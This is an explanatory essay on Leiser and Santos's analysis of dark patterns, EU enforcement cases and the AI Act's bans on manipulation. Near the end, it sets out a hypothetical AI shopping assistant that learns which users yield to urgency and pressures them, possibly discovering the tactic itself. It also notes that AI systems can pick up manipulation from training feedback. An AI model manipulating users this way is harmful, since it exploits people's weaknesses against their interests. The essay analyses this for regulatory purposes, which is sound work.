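# Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos on dark patterns and EU digital design law

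## What Leiser and Santos studied and what they argue

Dark patterns are designs in websites, apps and other digital services that deceive, manipulate or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. A common example is a subscription that takes one click to start and six to cancel. Every cancellation screen may be truthful, but the company has made the process so tiresome that some customers who meant to cancel keep paying.

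Amazon Prime is a case of this kind, and consumer bodies in Norway and the United States both acted on it. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2021 that Amazon was manipulating customers into staying subscribed. Amazon later made it easier to cancel, according to the Council's *Deceptive Design* page. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in June 2023. In its amended complaint, the FTC (2023) accused Amazon of using "user-interface designs known as 'dark patterns'" to enrol millions of people in Prime without their knowledge. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. According to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, $1.5 billion of that goes to customers and $1 billion to the FTC as a civil penalty, and Amazon must simplify cancellation.

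Both complaints concerned what a customer sees and clicks. In *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (2024), the legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos argue that regulators have mostly focused on this layer, the interface, and have neglected manipulation that companies build into the system architecture beneath it. The system architecture is the code, data flows and algorithms that determine, among other things, what the screen will show to whom. Most definitions of a dark pattern place it in the interface, which Leiser and Santos think is a mistake for some patterns. They take their working definition of manipulation from the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define it as influence that subverts a person's capacity to make a conscious decision. This definition doesn't require the influence to occur through a screen,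 so it can also cover manipulation in the system architecture.

### The authors and their database

When the article came out, Leiser was at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Santos was at Utrecht University's School of Law. Santos is still at Utrecht, where she is an assistant professor in law and technology. She has one doctorate in law, science and technology and another in computer science, according to the university's *Dr. Cristiana Teixeira Santos* page. Leiser has since left Vrije Universiteit and works as a consultant on AI and platform regulation. He is also a visiting professor at the Riga Graduate School of Law, which lists deceptive design, platform regulation and consumer and data protection among his research fields.

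Leiser came to the joint article from consumer law. *Illuminating Manipulative Design*, which he wrote with Yang, had observed that much of the legal scholarship dealt with privacy and data protection, and turned to the EU's general ban on unfair commercial practices. Santos works with computer scientists and design researchers, and has continued to work on the practical problem of proof. She and three co-authors, including Gunawan and Gray, later wrote *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (2025), on how enforcers can gather evidence of dark patterns. Leiser developed the distinction between surface tricks and system design in his own book, *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law* (2025).

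Leiser and Santos also helped build a public database of enforcement cases at deceptive.design, a website Harry Brignull started in 2010 as darkpatterns.org. According to its *About us* page, the site changed its name on advice from a policy lab at the World Wide Web Foundation, to avoid wording that might reinforce harmful stereotypes. (Leiser and Santos use "dark patterns" and "deceptive design" interchangeably.) Leiser, Santos and Kosha Doshi joined Brignull to add legal information, and their 2023 database became the basis of the site's legal listings. In the site's *Epilogue*, Brignull writes that he hoped to give designers inside companies a way to object to dark patterns, by showing their bosses which laws the patterns break and what other firms have paid for using them.

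In June 2026 deceptive.design's *Enforcement* page listed at least 100 cases, from Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States. The latest was a German competition case against Google dated 5 October 2023. The page still listed the FTC's suit against Amazon as "Pending" nine months after the settlement, so the database is best treated as a record of enforcement up to 2023. It also leans heavily towards privacy. The site's *Laws* page counted 70 enforcement actions under the EU's data protection regulation and one under its directive on unfair commercial practices, though a handful more appear under national consumer laws. Some of that imbalance may come from the search, as Leiser and Santos say they found more data protection decisions for the article because those were easier to find.

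### The laws in play

"Acquis" is the EU's term for its existing body of law. Leiser and Santos use "digital design acquis" for the part that governs how companies design digital services. No statute has that title, and legislators wrote the laws it covers for different purposes, from privacy to competition. By grouping these laws under one name, Leiser and Santos imply that rules on dark patterns now span all these fields and that authorities in each will help enforce them. They use the term somewhat inconsistently. Their introduction includes data protection and consumer law, but the table summarizing their analysis applies the term only to the four newest laws, even though their argument depends on all seven.

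| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that process personal data | National data protection authorities |
| ePrivacy Directive | Anyone who places or reads cookies and similar trackers on a user's device, or sends electronic marketing | National authorities, in many countries the data protection authority |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | Traders dealing with consumers | National consumer authorities and courts, with joint action across borders |
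| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online intermediaries; its ban on deceptive interfaces binds online platforms only | The European Commission for the largest platforms and search engines, national authorities for the rest |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | "Gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates | The European Commission |
| Data Act | Companies that hold data from connected products, and third parties that receive it | National authorities |
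| AI Act | Mainly companies that develop AI systems or put them to use | Mostly national market surveillance authorities |

The three older laws impose general duties. A data protection authority can object to a cookie banner because consent was not freely given or the company was not transparent, without using the term "dark pattern", which does not appear in the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive. Leiser and Santos class the four newer laws as specific to dark patterns because each has provisions on manipulative design. They also distinguish the laws by the type of harm. Data protection and consumer law address harm to individual users, whereas the DSA and DMA concern services so large that the harm is collective. The AI Act covers both.

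Some of this has changed since 2024. Leiser and Santos worked from drafts of the Data Act and the AI Act, both of which are now law. The European Commission (2026) has also imposed penalties under the DSA, fining the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of its service properly.

### Three levels of visibility

Earlier research mostly sorted dark patterns by technique. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, lists seven families, including nagging, obstruction and false urgency. Leiser and Santos borrow those labels but also sort the patterns by how hard they are to detect.

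*Visible* patterns are the ones an auditor can spot by using the service. Leiser and Santos call them "in-your-face" and give nagging and preselection as examples. In nagging, the service keeps interrupting with the same request. In preselection, the company has already made the choice and the user has to undo it.

*Darker* patterns are still in the interface or the wording, but users may well not notice them, and regulators have to look for them. Examples are terms and conditions or a privacy policy that are hard to find or navigate, a hidden option to withdraw consent, and a subscription that starts without notice when a free trial ends.

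The *darkest* patterns manipulate users through the system architecture. Developers may train an algorithm on records of people's behaviour and use it to steer each user towards choices that serve the company rather than the user. Leiser and Santos call the most personal form of this "hyper-nudging", in which the system tailors prompts to the individual. In the subscription example, a service might learn from a customer's behaviour that she is about to cancel, and from the behaviour of thousands of others which message, sent at what hour, gets people like her to stay. Every screen she sees could look ordinary, and an auditor who opened an account would see different screens and have nothing to compare them with. Some of these systems follow a fixed logic that an expert could trace, while others learn and vary in ways that even their developers cannot predict.

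The levels rank how hard a pattern is to detect, not how much harm it does. Leiser and Santos try to make this clear, but the levels' names can suggest a ranking of harm, as can their description of the darkest patterns as the "most insidious" form of digital manipulation. The distinction is needed because a crude trick on a service with millions of customers can easily do more harm than a subtle one that works occasionally. In the Amazon case, the FTC's complaint was about interface design, which puts the conduct in the first two levels, and it ended in a $2.5 billion settlement.

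The first two levels overlap. In their introduction, Leiser and Santos count designs that require "multiple clicks and user effort" as darker. But when they sort real cases, they put the Norwegian complaint about Prime's six-click cancellation under visible patterns, so the cancellation process could fit either level. Two of the OECD's families, obstruction and forced action, also appear at both levels. This overlap does not weaken the argument much, because Leiser and Santos reach the same verdict on both.

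The border between darker and darkest patterns matters more, and it raises a different problem. Leiser and Santos give the example of a highly personalised recommendation that succeeds when the user does something she would not have done without it. Read literally, that describes every recommendation that works, including one that leads a reader to a book she loves. To count as a dark pattern, the recommendation must also lead to a choice against the user's interests, a condition they state elsewhere. An outsider can seldom check that condition from the screen. Leiser and Santos concede this when they write that it is hard to tell the targeting of a person's weaknesses from tolerable persuasion.

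### The argument in two steps

Leiser and Santos first conclude that the older laws (the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the UCPD) deal sufficiently with visible and darker patterns but not yet adequately with the darkest. They base this on around 118 regulatory decisions, in which they found many cases about visible and darker patterns but no specific enforcement against the darkest.

That evidence bears more directly on enforcement than on law. A missing case can mean that the law does not cover the conduct, that nobody looked, or that there was little to find. Leiser and Santos mention a gap in the available evidence and a lack of enforcement capacity as possible explanations, and they acknowledge that there was no substantial evidence of widespread dark patterns aimed at individual vulnerabilities. The GDPR's duties of fairness and data protection by design are broad and are not limited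 to the interface. If a data protection authority already has the power to act against a manipulative algorithm and lacks only the engineers to examine it, it needs staff more than a new statute. Leiser and Santos do recommend that regulators bring in computer scientists, which makes sense whether the problem is the law or its enforcement.

In the second step, they turn to the four newer laws and claim that these could cover the darkest patterns. In their summary table, one column lists the DSA, the DMA and the Data Act as covering the interface and the user's experience of it, and the next column, headed "Authors' analysis", adds system architecture. Both columns list the AI Act as potentially covering system architecture, since its ban on manipulation is about what an AI system does to people's decisions, whether or not a screen is involved.

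Leiser and Santos are less settled on how a law gets from the first column to the second, and they argue for two routes at different points. Courts and regulators could interpret words such as "interface" broadly enough to include the algorithms behind it, or legislators could write system architecture into the text. They say that reading the DSA in this way would take "creative judicial interpretation", and they also call for a revision of the EU's digital rules to govern dark patterns at every level of visibility. The difference matters to companies and regulators. If interpretation is enough, the Commission could achieve much through guidelines, and Leiser and Santos ask it to issue some, covering voice assistants and virtual reality as well as screens. If it is not, those three laws won't cover the darkest patterns until the EU amends them.

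## What data protection and consumer authorities have punished

Leiser and Santos gathered their roughly 118 decisions from data protection, consumer and competition authorities up to the end of January 2023. For data protection they relied on GDPRhub, an online repository with cases in the original language and in machine translation. They read summaries of the decisions, picked out practices that resembled known dark patterns and used their own legal judgement to label them with the OECD's seven families. The authorities had almost never used the term "dark patterns".

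This method can show that an authority somewhere has acted against a practice, but not how often. Leiser and Santos did not try to collect every decision, and they give no count of how many of the 118 decisions involved a dark pattern, or how many involved each pattern. The search was also more likely to find interface cases, because its labels, the OECD's families, mostly describe things a user sees on the screen, such as a countdown clock or a pre-ticked box. A decision about an algorithm that picks the moment when a customer is most likely to give in would have had no obvious label.

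The consumer law findings rest on much less evidence than the data protection ones. Leiser and Santos cite eleven consumer cases in their footnotes, six of them British. UK consumer law comes from the same EU directives, so the British cases are useful examples of what the rules cover, but they are poor evidence of how active EU authorities are. Not all eleven are decisions. The Norwegian case about Amazon Prime was a complaint by a consumer body, and deceptive.design lists the UK case against the mattress company Emma as ongoing.

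### Practices and legal duties

The table gives one example of each main practice, with the level at which Leiser and Santos place it.

| Field | Practice | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Preselected consent | Visible | Caixabank, Spain: pre-ticked consent boxes |
| Data protection | Bundled consent | Visible | Add Event Staff, Spain: no separate consent for job search and commercial purposes |
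| Data protection | Obstructed refusal | Visible | Microsoft, France: the option to refuse cookies was on a second layer |
| Data protection | Nagging | Visible | Enel Energia, Italy: repeated unsolicited marketing |
| Data protection | Misleading information | Darker | Carrefour, France: cookies used for a purpose missing from the privacy policy |
| Data protection | Tracking without valid consent | Darker | Abanca, Spain: unnecessary cookies set before consent |
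| Consumer law | Obstructed refusal or cancellation | Visible | Ryanair, Italy: a service that was hard to refuse |
| Consumer law | False urgency | Visible | Emma, UK: a countdown to the end of a sale, with another sale straight after |
| Consumer law | Hidden costs | Darker | Adaptive Affinity, UK: subscription charges |
| Consumer law | Forced registration | Darker | Facebook, Italy: sign-up without disclosing the commercial use of data |

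Most of the data protection cases concern the duty to obtain consent. In December 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million. According to deceptive.design, Apple had switched on its "personalised ads" setting by default, and users had to go through several steps to turn it off. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent before it stores or reads non-essential information on someone's device. The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and given through a clear act, so someone who leaves a default setting alone has not consented. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice had applied the same reasoning to pre-ticked boxes in a case against the lottery site Planet49.

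A year earlier, the CNIL had fined Facebook €60 million for undermining users' freedom to refuse cookies. Facebook had made refusing more complicated than accepting and had not explained clearly how to refuse. Leiser and Santos use this decision twice, as an example of a visible pattern for the obstruction and of a darker one for the unclear names on the options. Their levels therefore classify practices, and a single case can involve several. The CNIL did not have to show in either case that users would have chosen differently with a better design, because it was enough that the consent was invalid.

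In consumer law, the UCPD's general test, as set out by Leiser and Caruana (2021) in *Dark Patterns*, is that a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to impair the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to make one she would not otherwise have made. False urgency can meet this test because it leads people to book before they have compared offers. Leiser and Santos give the travel sites Booking.com and Expedia as an example. After joint action by national authorities in the CPC network, both companies had changed how they presented accommodation offers by December 2020 to comply with EU consumer law. Leiser and Santos do not report any fine.

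The same design can breach both data protection and consumer law. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, found that Facebook had preselected the broadest possible consent to sharing data with other websites and apps. This was a default, like Apple's, but the authority treated it as undue influence and therefore an aggressive commercial practice. It could do so because it regards personal data as a form of payment. Leiser and Caruana recount that it had already rejected WhatsApp's argument that a transfer of users' data was not a commercial practice.

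### Do regulators look only at the interface?

Leiser and Santos's own sample contains a good deal of evidence against their conclusion that regulators tend to focus "exclusively" on dark patterns in the interface. They cite 21 decisions about organisations that placed advertising or other non-essential trackers on people's devices without prior consent. Other cases concerned trackers that remained in use after users refused them. The Spanish authority fined the airline Vueling €18,000, partly because it kept using non-essential cookies after users had clicked "reject all". On the websites of the Belgian press group Rossel, the number of non-essential cookies increased even though the user had tried to reject them.

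A banner that ignores "reject all" can look identical to one that honours it, so an investigator has to check what the browser has stored before and after the click. The fault is in the system architecture, yet Leiser and Santos class these cases as "darker" and place all darker patterns at the level of the interface and the user's experience of it. Their discussion of the darkest patterns includes Google's storing of location data after users had switched tracking off, and this is hard to reconcile with classing the banners as only "darker".

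Leiser and Santos count it as a dark pattern when a website sets cookies after the user has clicked "reject all", though it is debatable whether this is manipulation. Under the definition they adopt, manipulation subverts a person's capacity to decide, and this website lets the user decide and then disregards her decision. But the button also misleads her about what her click will do.

Leiser and Santos's conclusion is better supported in a narrower form. Regulators had already dealt with some of the code by early 2023, and the practices that had escaped enforcement were those that only the company could inspect. Cookies are stored on the user's device, where an outside investigator can find them. The logic that decides which offer or message each customer gets usually runs on the company's servers, and they found no decision that punished a company for manipulating people in that way.

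The Italian Competition Authority went a little further in January 2026, when it fined the travel agency eDreams a total of €9 million over its Prime subscription. According to an opinion by AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, the investigation concerned the Consumer Code's articles on unfair, misleading and aggressive practices. Much of the conduct was on the screen, including ambiguous information about the subscription's benefits, time pressure and artificial scarcity. But the authority also cited internal company documents about "reverse psychology" tactics, according to Travel Extra's *Italian court rules Edreams Prime users can face higher prices than non-subscribers* (the headline wrongly attributes the authority's ruling to a court). The authority also objected to undisclosed price differences that depended on how customers reached the site and whether they subscribed. An investigator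 who visited the site once would have missed them. eDreams "strongly rejects" the decision and is appealing, PhocusWire reports.

The sample can't be used to estimate how common the darkest patterns are, because a practice enters the record only if somebody notices it and an authority takes up the case and proves it. Suppose 1,000 companies use pre-ticked boxes and another 1,000 use an algorithm that exploits customers' weak moments. If authorities catch 5% of the pre-ticked boxes and none of the algorithms, the record will contain 50 cases of pre-ticked boxes and none of the algorithms, although the practices are equally common.

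Leiser and Santos partly concede this for the darkest patterns, but they also conclude from the same decisions that deceptive design is widespread among large and small organisations. That is probably true, but cases that authorities chose to pursue cannot show it. Surveys of websites are better evidence. Santos and Rossi, in *The emergence of dark patterns as a legal concept in case law*, cite a European Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on more than nine in ten of the most used websites and apps in Europe. They also think that consent patterns, especially in cookie banners, take up too large a share of both research and decisions because these are easier to see and inspect than other designs.

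### What each kind of authority can do

In some cases only one kind of authority can act. A false countdown clock may involve no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority reprimanded a government agency whose website gave visitors no proper means to refuse cookies. A consumer authority normally could not have done so, because the UCPD covers only traders. But the UCPD covers traders broadly. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a general safety net that applies before, during and after a transaction, and to any trader who targets consumers in the EU.

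Data protection and consumer authorities may both have a case when a company collects personal data from its customers, and Leiser and Caruana favour consumer law. They consider its idea of fairness wider than that of data protection law, and point out that it lets more people take part. The UCPD requires member states to let consumer groups or competitors with a legitimate interest challenge a practice, whereas the GDPR lets each state decide whether advocacy groups may complain without a mandate from someone affected. Under the UCPD, a court or authority can order a trader to stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence, and can prohibit a practice that has not yet begun.

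Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The eDreams case suggests that a fine alone may not be enough. After the fine, the consumer alliance Euroconsumers called on the company to end its practices and compensate customers, citing more than 3,000 complaints from Belgium, Spain, Italy and Portugal as a sign that the practices were continuing.

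Consumer law is weaker on fines than data protection law. A single data protection authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In consumer law, EU rules guarantee a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, and only when authorities act together across borders. Leiser and Caruana cite the European consumer organisation BEUC, which thinks this makes high penalties less likely. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, nearly forty times what eDreams has to pay, in a case that included pop-ups nudging children towards less private settings. Leiser and Caruana also admit that poor enforcement by authorities may be the hardest problem for consumer law.

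A year before that article, Leiser (2020) took a more balanced view in *'Dark Patterns'*, arguing for combining the two regimes so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of the other. In a later version, the book chapter *'Dark patterns'*, he finds the GDPR's idea of fairness unclear and that of consumer law much more developed, but he sees a use for the GDPR's duty of data protection by design, which requires organisations to build safeguards into their systems from the start. This duty looks like the more useful tool against manipulation beneath the interface, because an authority can object to how a company built its service without first finding a misleading screen.

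Combining the regimes would require the authorities to coordinate. Through the CPC network, the Commission can alert national consumer authorities to a breach that affects several countries and coordinate their response, but the network does not include data protection authorities. Leiser and Santos set out no mechanism for coordinating authorities in different fields. Santos and Rossi offer a first step, a common vocabulary that would help authorities coordinate and avoid gaps and overlaps between laws. The proposed DFA would also bring new enforcement rules, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

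### Calling a dark pattern by its name

Leiser and Santos advise regulators to use the term "dark pattern" in their decisions and to publicise the offenders, their practices and the penalties. They knew of only one decision that used the term, issued just after their sample ended. In that decision, from February 2023, the Italian data protection authority fined the marketing company Ediscom €300,000, or 2% of its turnover. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority adopts first decision on deceptive design patterns*, report that a visitor who refused marketing got a pop-up that asked again. The link for continuing without consent was on the page outside the pop-up, in smaller type. The authority described the conduct as a dark pattern, but fined Ediscom for breaching the GDPR's rules on fairness and transparency, consent, and data protection by design.

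Santos and Rossi hope that the term will deter companies through bad publicity and give regulators and researchers a common language. Neither they nor Leiser and Santos test whether it deters anyone. The benefit for research is easier to see. Leiser and Santos had to infer dark patterns from summaries, but the Italian authority has added a "dark pattern" tag to its online database, so anyone can search for such cases.

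However, the general term does not identify the design. The Ediscom decision mentions the guidelines on deceptive design by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, but uses none of the types they list. Santos and Rossi had to match the designs to the types themselves, and they classified the repeated request as a "privacy maze" and the inconspicuous link as "lacking hierarchy". The guidelines had no name for a feature that asked visitors for their friends' contact details.

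The term is still in use. In its statement on the eDreams fine, the Italian Competition Authority refers to persuasion "through dark patterns". But both authorities are Italian, so the two cases don't show that the practice has spread across the EU. India's consumer authority is more specific. In June 2026 it fined the education company PhysicsWallah for "basket sneaking", "confirm shaming" and "forced action" (Mishra, 2026, *CCPA Fines PhysicsWallah ₹5 Lakh For 'Basket Sneaking', 'Confirm Shaming'*). The fine was 500,000 rupees, only a few thousand euros, so any deterrent effect will have to come mostly from the publicity.

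## Manipulation built into the system, and the AI Act's ban

Leiser and Santos argue that regulators should look beyond the interface. Some services have no screen, and even on those that do, many of the company decisions that influence users concern the underlying system.

For the first reason, Leiser and Santos draw on the design researchers Janlert and Stolterman, who distinguish "surface-bound" interaction, through things people look at or touch, from "surface-free" interaction, through sound, gesture or posture. Smart speakers and many connected household devices are largely surface-free. A regulator who thinks of an interface as layout, colours and buttons might overlook a voice assistant that offers one product and never mentions a cheaper one.

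This is a reason to define the interface more broadly, though, and it doesn't require looking beneath the interface. Anyone can record what a voice assistant says, so a misleading answer may be as easy to catch as a misleading button.

The second reason supports Leiser and Santos's thesis more strongly. An algorithm selects what to recommend, data flows determine what the company knows about each user, and a reward schedule determines when the next notification arrives. Leiser and Santos describe social media platforms that vary the timing of notifications to keep users guessing when the next "like" will come. Users see the notifications but not the rule behind their timing. Leiser and Santos also place infinite scrolling and autoplay in the system architecture, which is less convincing, because anyone who uses the service for a few minutes will notice both.

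Their main real-world example is Google, which kept saving time-stamped location data after users had turned location tracking off in their privacy settings. The news report they cite covers a settlement of nearly $392 million in November 2022. Users could not have discovered the storage from the settings page, but the page was part of the deception because it led them to believe the switch did more than it did. The Attorney General of the District of Columbia explicitly mentioned dark patterns in a 2022 complaint against Google over location tracking. According to Gunawan and colleagues, the public version of the complaint drew on privacy policies, some internal correspondence and several versions of Google's interfaces. Much of that evidence was available to any user, even though the data collection was hidden.

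### Deterministic and stochastic patterns

Leiser and Santos call the darkest patterns *deterministic* if the system follows a fixed but hidden logic, and *stochastic* if it is a black box that can give different outputs for the same input. They think an outside auditor could still inspect a deterministic pattern, but that detecting a stochastic one requires insider information.

This division mixes up opacity and randomness. A trained neural network can give the same answer every time and still be too complex for anyone to explain. A ten-line program could choose at random whether to show each visitor a false countdown, and anyone who read the code would understand it.

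Some of Leiser and Santos's examples are hard to classify for this reason. Their example of a deterministic pattern is a highly personalised recommendation based on data about users' behaviour. Companies usually build such recommendation systems with machine learning, which Leiser and Santos associate with stochastic patterns. They list "shadow profiling" as stochastic, but a company can compile secret profiles of people without any randomness.

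An auditor can deal with randomness by repeating the test. If the coin-tossing program runs on 1,000 test visits, about 500 will show the countdown. Opacity is the bigger obstacle. The company may keep the system on its own servers, or the system may be too complex to explain even to someone with full access.

Regulators can audit a complex system without explaining how it calculates its results. An auditor with access can feed in the profiles of different customers and record what each one gets. Systems that keep learning are harder to audit, because the version under test may differ from the one that dealt with the customer who complained. In that case, the auditor needs the company's records of what the system did at the time.

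### Proving that a system manipulates people

Suppose two people open the same online shop and only one of them sees the message "offer ends in ten minutes". Leiser and Santos point out that the shop may be running an A/B test, in which it randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page to see which works better. The page may also have changed between the two visits, or the difference may be chance. In any of these cases, the difference has nothing to do with who the visitors are. Leiser and Santos suggest using multiple crawlers, programs that visit websites automatically, with different settings.

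Such a test might use 400 accounts. The investigator gives half of them a history of buying under time pressure and the other half a history of ignoring it. All the accounts visit the shop at the same times from similar devices. If the shop is running an ordinary A/B test, roughly equal shares of the two groups will see the countdown. If 120 accounts in the first group see it and only 20 in the second, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the shop is almost certainly responding to customers' behaviour.

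That would prove personalisation but not manipulation. The investigator still has to show that the message deceives people or exploits a weakness, and that it changes what they buy. The investigator can't show this with automated accounts, because they have no preferences of their own.

The company may already have the missing evidence if it has run A/B tests, which are experiments on its customers. The company's records could show how much a countdown raised sales and whether managers knew about the effect. Enforcers can demand these records, but academics normally cannot. Gunawan and colleagues think internal evidence, especially staff correspondence, is uniquely able to show that a company benefited unjustly and, to some extent, that it meant to deceive.

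Gunawan and colleagues examined seven enforcement cases, four from the EU and three from the United States, which they chose because the case documents named dark patterns or cited research on them. They infer that in every case the enforcers relied on their own expert reading of screens and other material. In the FTC's cases against the phone company Vonage and the games company Epic, the evidence also included internal communications. The researchers do not identify a test of a personalisation algorithm in any of the seven cases.

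Experiments can help, as they did in the French decision against Facebook. The CNIL cited a study by Nouwens and colleagues in which moving the "reject" button to a second layer of the cookie banner increased acceptance by 23.1%. The researchers could run that experiment because they could build both banners themselves. To run a similar one on a personalised pattern, they would need the company's targeting system or a good imitation of it.

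Leiser and Santos recommend that regulators bring in technical experts. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, give an idea of what those experts could do. They interviewed nine practitioners in the EU between January and April 2025, six of them from data protection and consumer authorities. The interviewees mostly used automated tools to collect evidence and pick out suspicious services, and left people to decide whether a company had broken the law. One consumer official was surprised that a language model found more possible dark patterns than the staff had. An interviewee from a data protection authority found it hard to accept such a model's output without question.

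Even with better software, the tools won't be able to verify a message such as "only two left". A scan can record the message, but investigators need the company's stock records to check whether it is true, and they get those through written requests or unannounced inspections. Technical experts know which records to ask for and how to read them, so they are most useful to an authority that is willing to use these powers.

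Rossi and Parkin also report a concern that companies may move their deceptions to the back end as regulators get better at scanning for visible ones. Manipulation would then shift to where Leiser and Santos think enforcement is weakest. The concern comes from a small group of practitioners, and the study does not measure whether companies are doing this.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's ban on manipulation does not depend on the definition of an interface. Leiser and Santos used the January 2024 draft of the Act, which differs little from the adopted text. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

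| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
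| Harm | Significant harm to that person or others, which has occurred or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or others, which has occurred or is reasonably likely |

An authority has to establish every element in the relevant column and a plausible causal link between them. It also has to show that the product is an AI system, which excludes some of the darkest patterns. A privacy switch that fails to stop data collection doesn't need AI, so the ban would probably not have covered Google's storage of location data. It also would not cover a countdown that a programmer has set to restart every hour.

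#### Technique or vulnerability

Leiser and Santos doubt that subliminal techniques, which influence people below the threshold of awareness, have much effect. They cite a meta-analysis by Trappey that found a negligible and statistically insignificant effect, and they report proposals to replace the term with one that covers a broader range of manipulation techniques.

This objection is stronger against the original proposal than against the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones. The text that Leiser and Santos quote already includes these additions. If subliminal messages rarely work, that part of the ban will rarely apply, but an authority can still rely on the parts covering manipulative and deceptive techniques.

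The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret both manipulative and deceptive techniques broadly. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. One of their examples is a system that uses a person's data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, which is close to what Leiser and Santos call hyper-nudging. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam.

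The AI Act's ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission recognises that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to better feedback in training. This matters when developers cannot predict what a system will learn. However, the Commission does not treat incidental manipulation as banned if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

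Article 5(1)(b) does not require any particular technique, but its short list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, impatience or a weakness for bargains. A company that exploits these can still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

#### Distorted behaviour

The European Commission draws on the UCPD for this element. An authority has to show that the technique can substantially impair people's decisions, but not that anyone behaved differently. The usual benchmark is the average member of the group that the system affects.

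The average-person benchmark suits a banner that everyone sees, but a system that finds the few people who will give in may have no effect on the average person. According to the European Commission, authorities may also assess the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

#### Significant harm

Leiser and Santos object that the meaning of "significant harm" is unclear, since it could range from wasted time, addiction or a loss of autonomy to damage to democracy. The adopted Act still does not define the term. The European Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says that wider harm to society may compound them. Its criteria for significance include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

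These criteria help, but they conflict when a system slightly harms a great many people. The European Commission treats the number of victims as relevant but also expects the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". It adds that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

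### A shopping assistant as a test case

An online marketplace could have an AI shopping assistant that learns from past purchases which users yield to urgency, then warns only those users that stock is running out. It might pressure 10,000 people this way, each of whom would spend €25 a month on things they would not otherwise have bought.

The assistant counts as an AI system because it learns whom to pressure. If the warnings are false, the technique is deceptive. If they are true, the company will argue that it is only giving customers useful information. But it gives the warnings only to people who buy more when they hear them. This suggests that the purpose is pressure, so the authority could argue that the technique is manipulative. It makes no difference if the assistant discovered the tactic by itself while maximising sales.

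Article 5(1)(b) would probably not apply, because yielding to urgency is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. It could apply if the assistant had learned to single out people in financial difficulty.

To show distorted behaviour, the authority could ask whether the company had withheld the warnings from a random sample of susceptible users. If those users spent €25 less a month than the others, the company's own records would show the effect.

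The case would probably fail on harm. The extra spending totals €3 million a year but only €300 per person, and the customers have the goods. For most of them, that is unlikely to count as significant harm, though it might for someone who then can't pay the rent. The case would be much stronger if the assistant were pushing expensive loans.

The UCPD's general test, which depends on professional diligence and the effect on consumers' decisions, has no such threshold, so in this example the older law covers more than the new one. This counts against Leiser and Santos's view that the older laws do not deal adequately with the darkest patterns, at least if "adequately" refers to what the laws prohibit. The authority would need the same records from the company under either law.

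### Risk assessment under Article 9

Leiser and Santos suggest that Article 9 of the AI Act could also extend to algorithmic dark patterns and to designs that cause addiction or loss of control. They base this on the risk assessment the article requires for high-risk AI systems, which covers known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy and consumer protection.

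This would have an advantage over the ban because the company would have to look for manipulation in its own system, which it can fully access, and an authority would not have to prove significant harm first.

But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and reading "risk" broadly does not change which systems those are. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and emotion recognition. An ordinary shopping assistant or video feed is not among them. The assistant might become high-risk if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness or inferred their emotions from their voices.

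### The law in December 2026

Article 9 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The law firm Cooley reports that the postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

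The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*) but do not change the test for manipulation.

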